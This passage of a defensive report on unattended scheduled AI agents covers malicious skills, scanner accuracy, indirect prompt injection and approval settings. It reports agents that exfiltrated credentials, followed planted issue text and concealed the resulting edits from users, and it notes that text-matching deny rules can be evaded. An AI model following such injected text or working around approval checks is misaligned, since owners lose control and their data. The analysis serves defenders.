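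If a scheduled agent has a terminal, it may try to install a skill's prerequisite itself, since no person is there to do it or to refuse. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 account from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, in which a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" led both developers and AI agents to run malicious installation steps.

Two other skills in Koi's audit needed no installer. They searched a prediction market as promised, but a line buried in the working code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever a search ran. A scheduled job would trigger such code every morning. After a single use of one skill in *MalSkillBench*, every later agent session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the owner never used that skill again.

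In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub. Their scanner combines fixed rules with language models that judge the text. They checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can prepare an agent to accept code that a person would reject. They did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum (*Technical Report*, 2026).

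The largest academic studies found much lower shares. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index GitHub. They used pattern matching and a language model to flag 4,287 skills, then ran each one in an isolated container with fake credentials and monitored its files and network traffic. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious by manual review. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The method can miss a skill that matches none of the initial patterns or waits longer than the 60-second test before acting.

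Three other studies used different definitions or samples. The detector in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of those flagged. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills that hide a malicious purpose, and separately counts skills that announce one and skills meant for security testing. *ClawdPwned* identifies 49 OpenClaw skills as "likely malicious".

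| Study | Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February 2026 | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | OpenClaw's skills repository | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
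| *MalSkills* | Seven registries | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills* | Three marketplaces | 134,934 | 82 (hidden only) | 0.06% |

Part of the spread reflects real differences in the share of malicious skills, because the studies looked at different registries at different times, and one campaign can fill a small registry quickly. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their confirmed cases to a single actor, and the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* came mostly from a few large campaigns. A share of 12% therefore doesn't mean that a carefully chosen skill has a 12% chance of being malicious. In the Snyk scan, the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh had no critical findings, although the researchers warn that attackers can inflate download counts.

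Estimates of the proportion of malicious skills also differ. *SKILLLITE* repeats a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry", which would make the registry about 4,000 skills. Koi gives a nearly identical count of 824, but in a registry of over 10,700. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites another early estimate, from Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills analysed were malicious.

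Some published attack counts are actually counts of weaknesses. A Snyk post (2026) has "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its headline, but that figure covers skills with any security issue, including mild ones such as reading outside web pages. The underlying research found critical issues in 534 skills and 76 confirmed cases of malicious payloads.

Koi and Snyk both promote scanners in the publications that report these counts, and larger numbers help sell them. The academic groups also have a stake, since several test detectors they built. Their counts are easier to assess when the groups report how many suspected cases remained after review, as Liu and colleagues do at each step.

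### Weaknesses in honest skills

A skill can endanger the job even if its author means well. Li and colleagues looked only for accidental flaws and confirmed 315 ClawHub skills in which text supplied by the agent could run as a command. They reproduced 22 such flaws in a test environment, and 21 worked from start to finish.

The triage skill could have a flaw like this if it passes an email's subject line to a script, because a sender could write a subject that the computer interprets as a command. The attack often works without a flaw in the skill's code, because the agent's shell, the program that interprets its commands, can act on the text before the script starts. Li and colleagues tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent and planted instructions in the content it read. The agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of cases, but the command reached a flaw inside the skill in only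 5.0%. They conclude that agent software should stop passing skill arguments through a shell.

Nearly half of the skills whose packages the researchers could identify relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. Text from the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of these skills, so outdated packages matter less than their number implies. In most of the affected skills, the vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill, so pinning the first release would have kept it.

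### What scanners catch and what they flag by mistake

Hermes blocks a job prompt if it contains a web request that sends a secret in its authorisation header, even when the request goes to GitHub. It applies a looser scan to skill text. Nous Research explains that this lets its bundled GitHub skills load, since they include example commands that log in this way. The choice is reasonable because GitHub skills need to log in to be useful, but it means that text from an outside publisher gets a lighter check than text the owner wrote.

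Other scanners have the same difficulty. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper on a library of skills for researchers, reports a scan that marked 11 skills with at least one critical finding. The library's maintainers traced a recurring false alarm to skills that read their own access key and send it to their own service, which is how such skills normally work. They confirmed and fixed one problem found by another rule. On skills.sh, a static scan flagged destructive commands that a skill's documentation listed as ones the agent must never run.

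Two studies measured both detection and false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's Skill Scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners that ClawHub uses with the judgement of two human annotators. The annotators' standard was broader, because they marked any skill with a definite concern that needed human review, whether or not it was malicious.

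| Scanner | Problem skills it flagged | Acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| ClawHub's static analysis | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal, as used by ClawHub | 25% | 15% |

The ClawHub rates come from 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could match to an archive, so they may not hold for the whole registry. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill scanners, also found that a scanner that raises few false alarms may detect very little, while a more sensitive one can raise many false alarms.

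The scanners often disagree. Among 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three had checked, Xiong and Zhang found 23,702 that at least one scanner flagged and another passed. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners examine different things, but it leaves a registry without a simple way to combine the results. Registry scans also miss some attacks. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

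False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry than for the owner of one job. Suppose that 2% of a registry's 1,000 skills are malicious, close to the share that Snyk's researchers confirmed. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner would flag about 18 of the 20 malicious skills and 539 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 30 would be for a malicious skill. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found in practice that at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by static analysis alone were malicious.

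The owner of the triage job has one skill to check, so investigating an alarm takes only as long as reading a folder. *Context Matters* (2026) recommends also checking the repository around a flagged skill, because a command that looks suspicious alone may make sense as part of the project. A clean result is weaker evidence. Of the skills in Xiong and Zhang's pool that no scanner had flagged, the annotators would have sent about 24% to a person for review.

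## How malicious prompts and upstream content can steer a run

Even if the triage skill contains no malicious instructions, other text in the run can change what the agent does. Some of it is in the prompt before the agent starts, and the agent encounters the rest while reading mail and issues. How the text enters the run determines who can write it and whether anything checks it before the agent reads it.

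### Where hostile text can enter

A hostile instruction does the most harm in the job prompt, because the agent treats that text as its assignment on every run. The owner may put it there by mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. Someone who copies a job prompt from a colleague or a web page takes the same risk each time the job runs.

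A misled agent can also write a hostile job prompt. Suppose the owner asks an agent in a chat to read a web page and set up a weekly check, and the page contains an injected instruction. If the agent copies that instruction into the job, a stranger's text becomes the stored prompt, and later runs can't detect that it came from the page. OpenClaw caps the tools available to agent-created jobs, and the agent can't widen the cap afterwards. This limits what such a job can do, but the hostile text remains in the prompt at each run.

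Mail, issues and web pages arrive during the run as the results of tool calls, so restricting who may message the agent does little to keep them out. By default, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender on most chat channels with a pairing code and doesn't process the message. But if the agent's job is to read the inbox, the same stranger's email still reaches it. Vetting the connection doesn't help much either. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file into the model's context.

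Text can become dangerous just by being posted where agents will read it. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, then realised that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

When a pre-run script's output includes text written by strangers, that text enters with the prompt, so it sits closer to the owner's instructions than a tool result does. One of Nous Research's sample scripts passes on only the number of new issues, which can't contain an instruction, but a script that passes on issue titles could include instructions written by a stranger.

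If the owner chains Hermes jobs through the `context_from` setting, hostile text can travel from one job to the next. In Nous Research's example, one job collects stories from the website Hacker News, a second ranks them and a third drafts posts for social media. Someone who writes a headline that the first job collects may be able to influence the third, which never opens the website. By then, the text looks like output from the owner's own job. Anthropic describes the same danger with sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts. If the main agent trusts their output more than raw tool results, an injection gains trust by passing through a sub-agent.

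The chain can also pass on old text, because Hermes uses the most recent completed output and doesn't wait for a job that is still running. The triage job could therefore receive hostile text from yesterday's run of another job, even after the owner has deleted the message it came from.

Some jobs start in response to an event instead of at a set time. In Hermes, a webhook (a web address that another service calls to report an event) can start a job when, for example, a pull request receives feedback. OpenClaw can start an agent when mail arrives in Gmail. Anyone who can cause the event can choose when the agent runs, and often supplies part of what it reads. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises owners to distrust such content even if it comes from a system they control, because a trustworthy mail server still delivers messages from strangers. OpenClaw gives each Gmail message its own session,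 which keeps the conversations separate but doesn't change the agent's tools or file access.

OpenClaw tells the agent in every unattended run to deliver a finished result instead of a plan or a question. A scheduled job's prompt can override this instruction, but a run triggered by an outside event can't.

The table shows who can use each entry point and what checks the text first. In Hermes, the looser scan for skill text runs on the assembled prompt. Hermes also puts script output and the output of earlier jobs in that prompt, so the scan may cover them too, although Nous Research mentions it only for skills.

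| Way in | Who can write there | Check before the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Job prompt | The owner, an agent the owner chats with, anyone who can edit the job table | Hermes scans it when someone creates or edits the job |
| Mail, issues, web pages | Anyone who can send or post | OpenClaw marks them as external; Anthropic's coding and office agents can inspect them |
| Pre-run script output | Whoever wrote the data that the script prints | The script's own filtering, and possibly Hermes's looser scan |
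| Output of an earlier job | Anyone who could steer that job | Possibly Hermes's looser scan |
| Webhook or email trigger | Anyone who can cause the event | OpenClaw marks the content, unless the owner has turned this off |

### From a public issue to a tool call

Suppose a stranger wants one bug to disappear from the owner's task list. On Monday evening, they open an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report. One paragraph is a fake tracker rule requiring anyone who processes the issue to first mark a certain older task as finished.

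The scheduler starts the triage job at 07:00 on Tuesday. Hermes scanned the job prompt months ago, and the prompt hasn't changed since. The agent loads its skill, reads the mail and fetches new issues from the tracker. The tool result includes the stranger's issue along with thirty others.

The model now chooses its next action based on a context that contains the job prompt, the skill and the issue. If it treats the paragraph as a rule that applies to its work, it calls the file tool and marks the older task as finished. The call uses the usual tool and file with the job's own credentials, so a permission check would not block it. The agent then writes the digest, which may not mention the change.

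*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common technique in which the attacker presents a malicious task as a prerequisite for the user's own task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that closely resembles one on the triage job. A user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contained hidden instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack the paper shows, the agent did this and gave the user a normal-looking summary.

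Both attacks try to make the agent do something close to its normal work. An instruction to empty a bank account would stand out in an email-triage run, but marking a message as read is something the agent might do several times each morning.

### What the schedule gives an attacker

Everyone in the channel can tell when the job runs if its digest appears shortly after seven every weekday. Outsiders can work this out from commit times if the task repository is public. They can then post an issue at 06:55, when the agent is likely to read it before any maintainer does, and edit it an hour later.

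The task also stays the same from run to run, so an attacker can write text that fits it. On GitHub, where a text file in the repository defines the agent, anyone who can read the repository can read the agent's instructions. Hermes and OpenClaw are open source, and anyone can pay to use most of the models they run on, so an attacker can build a similar job and test hundreds of messages before sending one.

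If the first message fails, the attacker can send another the next day. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers kept finding attacks that worked. An isolated session makes retrying easier because it starts without the earlier conversation in which a similar message looked suspicious.

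A person watching the agent might notice it opening the wrong file and stop it. The triage job's owner sees only the digest unless they read the session records, and even those may not help much. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call. Dziemian and colleagues also consider tool logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

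### Checks that act on text

Hermes scans stored job prompts, and any extra instructions the owner adds to a manual run, for text patterns that are known signs of an attack. According to Nous Research, the scan blocks invisible Unicode tricks, attempts to install a backdoor through SSH (a protocol for logging in to other machines) and obvious attempts to send secrets elsewhere. An instruction to mark a task as finished matches none of these patterns, and an honest owner might write the same sentence.

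The scan also runs too early to see the mail and issues. Nous Research describes it as part of creating and updating jobs, so someone who edits the job table directly may avoid it. Even a scan of the complete prompt just before the run would miss everything the agent fetches afterwards, which for the triage job includes nearly all the text that strangers write.

OpenClaw puts incoming external content between boundary markers, labels the source as external and in most cases adds a security notice. The markers contain a random part, which makes it hard for a sender to fake the closing marker and add text that looks trusted. OpenClaw also removes certain character strings that some self-hosted models interpret as the start of a system or assistant message, because an email could use them to insert a fake one.

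OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, part of its published threat model, calls the wrapper "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can weaken. The owner can also turn marking off with the `allowUnsafeExternalContent` setting, which exists for scheduled jobs as well as for Gmail and other triggers. OpenClaw recommends the setting only for brief, tightly limited debugging, so an owner who inherits a job should check that nobody left it on.

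A classifier is a separate model that judges whether text contains an attack. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, tool calls pass through software that can inspect their results before the main model reads them. Anthropic says a small, fast model can serve as the classifier. This adds delay and misses some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to looking for evidence of an attack afterwards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines a marking technique called spotlighting with a detection product called Prompt Shields.

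Developers also train models to ignore instructions in tool results. This is the only one of these defences that the triage job has wherever it runs, although its strength depends on the model. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

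### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, from 2024, tests agents against a fixed set of attacks, so a low score may mean only that developers have prepared for those attacks. In later tests, people or programs search for new attacks on current models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a large public competition that tested this kind of attack. Gray Swan, an AI testing company, ran it with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered office and household tools, coding, and operating a computer through its screen. Each scenario gave the attacker one place to write, such as an email or a code comment.

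In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Participants made 8,648 successful attacks, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted for the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

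The test's success rates are higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Most models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. In a later comparison on Kimi K2, attacks that had succeeded in the competition worked 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

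The requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but their replies often revealed it. Whether the reply reveals the action matters less for an unattended job. If the 07:10 digest shows that the agent sent a file to a stranger at 07:05, the owner finds out too late to stop it.

Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, reports further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers now publish results from Gray Swan's benchmarks in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

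Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, which gives a 0.2% chance that a single prompt injection attempt succeeds and a 2.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts does. The card gives the same two measures for the other Claude versions it compares in detail. The newest figures come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

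| Test | Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | not given |
| Competition, Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | not given |
| Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
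| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Same | Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | not given | 2.3% within 15 |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | not given | 94.3% within 15 |

Attack success rates from different tests aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the attacks used. In the competition, where many of the attempts were poor, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. The same model was also tested on a benchmark of attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong". There, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time.

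Attack success rates also depend on the setting. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker that adapted its attacks succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. In a browser, where professional testers wrote the attacks, it reports a success rate of about 31% before safeguards. An owner who read only the 0.5% in the table might badly underestimate the risk to a job that works through a browser.

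Most of these numbers come from the developers. Anthropic tested its own models and its rivals' for the Opus 5 card, and its own came out best. The tracker gives some independent support, since iAfrica reports that Anthropic's models were close behind Google's leading pair. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, but it also works with developers. It created 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on injection.

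The largest differences are between models. In the tracker's results, some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are far easier to hijack than the leading closed ones. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the triage job, the choice of model can matter more than any change to the prompt's wording.

### Attackers who adapt

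Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups, tested 12 published defences against attackers who study the particular defence they face. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

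The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they expected to work best. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks, with a score for each new version. They trained another model on the scores to write better attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Spotlighting, the marking technique that Microsoft uses, cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as low as 1%, but the rewriting method succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text was no better as a defence. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the rewritten ones 96%. Of four classifiers, three let through more than 90% of the rewritten attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Many successful messages looked harmless on their own,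 so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block much legitimate text.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results show that an attacker with enough time and feedback could break the defences, but not how often a real attacker would. The rewriting method had a large computing budget and access to a classifier's confidence in each attempt. Someone who emails the triage job usually sees nothing unless the attack works, though rehearsing on a copy of the job would provide some of that feedback. Nasr and colleagues tested defences added to models from 2025 or earlier, so the 95% isn't an estimate for a current model like Opus 5. They still recommend classifiers as one layer, because classifiers stop simple attacks and are easy to add.

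A more recent case suggests that the problem persists. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode found an attack success rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. It also reports that an outside researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

### Whether better models are enough

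Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell by nearly two thirds on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. OpenClaw now tells owners that the choice of model is "a meaningful mitigation" and the first and cheapest layer of defence.

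How attacks transfer between models also supports this view. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models in the competition. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who posts the same text on hundreds of trackers, hoping to steer any agent that reads it, would probably succeed with the weaker ones. An owner with a robust model has good reason to expect most such attempts to fail.

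The results on transfer between models are less reassuring about skilled attackers. In Dziemian and colleagues' set, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who finds one such method can reuse it widely until developers train against it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns in iAfrica's report that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions.

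The other objection is that even a low success rate is too high when attackers can keep trying. A rate of 0.2% means one success in about 500 attempts, and each attempt takes the sender almost no effort. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about agents that process thousands of outside messages a day. The triage job reads far fewer messages, and only hostile ones pose this risk, so the risk over a year depends mainly on whether anyone targets the job. PYMNTS describes even a 1% rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

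The two sides agree more than they appear to. Anthropic publishes some of the best results but still writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and can't stand alone. OpenClaw recommends strong models but adds that adaptive attackers have achieved success rates above 80% against the best defences. Both differ from the optimists mainly over how much an owner may leave to the model. The evidence supports relying on a strong model to ignore the crude attacks in a public tracker, but not to protect something the owner couldn't bear to lose once.

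Any such reliance also assumes that the strong model runs the job. OpenClaw's guidance on model choice is inconsistent. Its prompt injection page tells owners not to use smaller or older models for untrusted inboxes, but its automations page recommends lighter models for routine jobs such as summaries and triage because they cost less. Both pieces of advice apply to the triage job. Since that job reads strangers' mail and can write to a repository, the owner should follow the security advice or take away the job's tools before giving it a cheaper model.

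A job can also switch models when its first one fails. OpenClaw lets an owner list fallback models for this, and its example list ends with a free version of Llama 3.3 70B, a small model by current standards. An outage at 07:00 could leave that model to read the inbox. The owner can prevent this by setting an empty fallback list, but an outage would then mean a missed digest. Nous Research says that a Hermes job with a pinned model never falls back to another provider, while an unpinned job uses whatever fallback list the owner has configured.

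How much a remaining risk of 0.2% matters depends on what the misled agent can do. If someone tricks the triage agent into marking a task as finished, the owner can restore the entry from the repository's history, but they can't take back a contract the agent has forwarded from the inbox. OpenClaw therefore advises owners to enforce limits outside the model, through tool restrictions, approvals and isolated environments, wherever they couldn't accept the damage from a successful attack. It also suggests having a separate agent without dangerous tools read the untrusted mail first.

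## What a run may do when nobody can approve it

Tool restrictions and isolated environments work whether or not the owner is awake, but approval needs a person. In an interactive session, an agent that is about to delete a folder can stop and ask. If the triage job reaches the same point at 07:04, the software around it can refuse, send the question to the owner's phone and wait, rely on an approval the owner gave earlier, let another model decide, or go ahead because the owner approved everything in advance.

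Permission prompts are a weak check even when someone is there to answer them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Compared with new users, experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often, but they also interrupted it more often while it worked. An unattended run has nobody watching to interrupt it.

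### Refusing

By default, Hermes immediately blocks dangerous shell commands in scheduled runs, because its `cron_mode` setting is `deny`. It identifies these commands by checking each one, before running it, against a list of patterns such as recursive deletion or a download piped straight into a shell. When a command matches during a chat, Hermes asks the user whether to run it. The contributor teknium1, who proposed `cron_mode`, noted that scheduled jobs had previously approved every dangerous command silently because no user was there to ask.

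Docker's agent software has a stricter `restricted` profile for unattended runs, which allows only the tool calls it classes as safe. Hermes blocks only what is on its list, so it would allow an unfamiliar command that Docker's profile would deny. Docker still describes the profile as an extra layer of defence, not a security boundary.

A scheduled job that Codex created can use Codex's apps, which connect to outside services. If an app needs interactive approval, OpenClaw stops and shows a message on how to recover. It never switches to broader or different credentials.

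A refusal leaves the owner's work undone, and in Hermes this can include harmless work. A script in the code-execution tool can delete files without being checked against the pattern list, so Hermes allows or blocks the whole script before it starts. Under `deny`, it blocks even a script that only sorts issues by date. The owner also needs to know about the refusal. OpenClaw detects the structured error that a blocked command returns, so it doesn't record the run as a success.

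Refusing shell commands doesn't stop mistakes the agent makes with the file tool, such as marking the wrong task as finished. Hermes also skips the pattern check when its terminal runs in a container, because the container protects the host machine, but this leaves any repository the owner mounted inside the container unprotected.

A refused agent may also look for another way to do the same thing. Nous Research expects this, writing that under `deny` "the agent must find another path". This helps if the agent finds a safer command, but it may find an equally harmful one that isn't on the list. Owners can add their own deny rules, which also apply in containers. An agent blocked by one of these rules gets an error with an instruction not to retry or rephrase the command. The rules match the text of a command, so a script or a renamed program can get past them.

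### Waiting for a remote answer

OpenClaw can send an approval card to the devices or chats the owner has connected for approvals, and the run waits for an answer. If it can't reach any of them, the `askFallback` setting in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* applies. This setting denies the command by default, but the owner can change it to `full`, which allows the command even though nobody could have seen the request.

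Waiting for approval takes the owner's time and attention. A digest due at 07:10 may arrive at 09:00, after the owner has looked at their phone, and by then the inbox has changed. Hermes therefore immediately blocks a command that needs approval if another program started the session through a webhook, instead of waiting the 300 seconds it allows in a chat.

The wrong person may answer an approval request. *CVE-2026-28473*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2 that let a client with general write permission, but without permission to approve commands, approve or deny one by sending `/approve` in a chat. Even the right person may not be able to judge the request. Anthropic points out that a developer can usually read a shell command, while an office worker shouldn't have to. An approval card that shows one command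 also gives the approver little information about the forty emails that led to it.

The run can avoid waiting for approval by ending with a proposal. Levi (2026), in *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents*, recommends draft emails and draft pull requests (a pull request is a proposed change that a person merges later). The triage agent could propose its edits to the task file this way, and the owner would review the actual change instead of a command. Levi writes for a security company, but the advice doesn't depend on its product. The owner would have to review a proposal every weekday, and someone who merges 250 similar proposals a year may come to read them as carelessly as permission prompts.

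### Standing grants

If the owner answers an OpenClaw approval card with "Always allow", later runs of that job can repeat the action without asking. OpenClaw limits the scope of this grant, and the owner can list and revoke grants. Under the strictest prompt setting, `always`, OpenClaw asks every time, even if a grant exists. An optional strict mode requires approval each time code is passed directly to an interpreter such as Python, because permission to run Python would otherwise cover any Python program.

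In Hermes, an approval given in a chat can carry over to scheduled jobs. Answering "always" to a prompt adds the pattern to a permanent list of approvals, which scheduled runs follow even under `deny`. An owner who permanently approves recursive deletion to clear out an old project may also have approved it for the 07:00 job. If the owner later removes the entry, a session that is already running may keep the approval until Hermes restarts.

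Hermes can also suggest additions to the list with `hermes approvals suggest`, which searches the last 90 days for commands the owner approved at least twice. It never proposes recursive deletion or other destructive classes of command, and it adds nothing until the owner picks an entry. Nous Research's sample output includes `git push *`, approved 14 times. That pattern also covers a forced push, which can overwrite a repository's history, and approval of 14 ordinary pushes is no evidence that the owner would approve a forced one. Nous Research's example of a deny rule, `git push --force*`, blocks the usual form of a forced push but wouldn't match a command with the flag at the end.

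Lecture slides from UT Austin set a stricter standard. An approval should cover only the exact effect that the person reviewed, expire soon, and become invalid if the content changes. This works for a one-time action like publishing a set of grades, but the triage job can't meet the standard because its edits are different every morning. The closest alternative is a grant that allows one kind of edit to one file until a set date.

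A permission that looks narrow can allow a lot, as one of Anthropic's own incidents shows. Claude Cowork could send network traffic only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher placed a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants every function reachable through it. It now blocks requests to its service that don't carry the session's own token.

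A broad grant is useful immediately, but the harm comes later and may fall on colleagues who share the repository. Levi describes how permissions accumulate when a job fails at 2am because it lacks one, its author adds it, and nobody ever removes it. The run that eventually goes wrong has every permission added after earlier failures.

### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model-based classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place. Anthropic reports that it misses about 17% of agent actions that go beyond what the user asked for and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

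A false alarm rate of 0.4% is easy to tolerate when a user is there to correct the mistakes. If a triage run used 40 commands and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block would be 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%. The owner would find something missing from the job's work on roughly one morning in seven. The misses are worse, because they include some of the actions the owner most wanted to prevent. The 17% miss rate is also a poor guide to how often attackers would succeed, since the targeted attack on auto mode that Heaton reported succeeded far more often. Anthropic presents the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

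Hermes uses a similar method in chats. Its default `smart` mode has a second model approve low-risk commands, deny dangerous ones and pass uncertain cases to the user. OpenClaw began testing an optional `auto` mode in June 2026. According to codepipelines' *OpenClaw adds auto approvals for exec commands* (2026), this mode applies fixed rules first, then uses a reviewer model separate from the agent's own, then asks a person. If nobody is present, the system must still either refuse the uncertain commands or wait for approval.

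### Approving everything in advance

A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes running commands on the host machine without approval prompts as the default. An owner will see an approval card at 07:04 only if they have already turned prompts on.

A Hermes owner can set `cron_mode` to `approve`, which lets scheduled jobs run commands on the dangerous list. Setting `approvals.mode` to `off` removes the approval prompts from every chat and scheduled job in the profile, so someone who is tired of prompts in one chat could change their unattended jobs by mistake. Typing `/yolo` in a chat affects only that chat. In all of these modes, Hermes still blocks commands that would wipe the system disk, and a scheduled run can't exceed a spending limit set for an MCP server.

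Levi notes that command-line agents started from ordinary cron typically have their tool use approved in advance and can access everything the user's account can. No run waits for approval or fails for lack of it, but every mistake takes effect at once.

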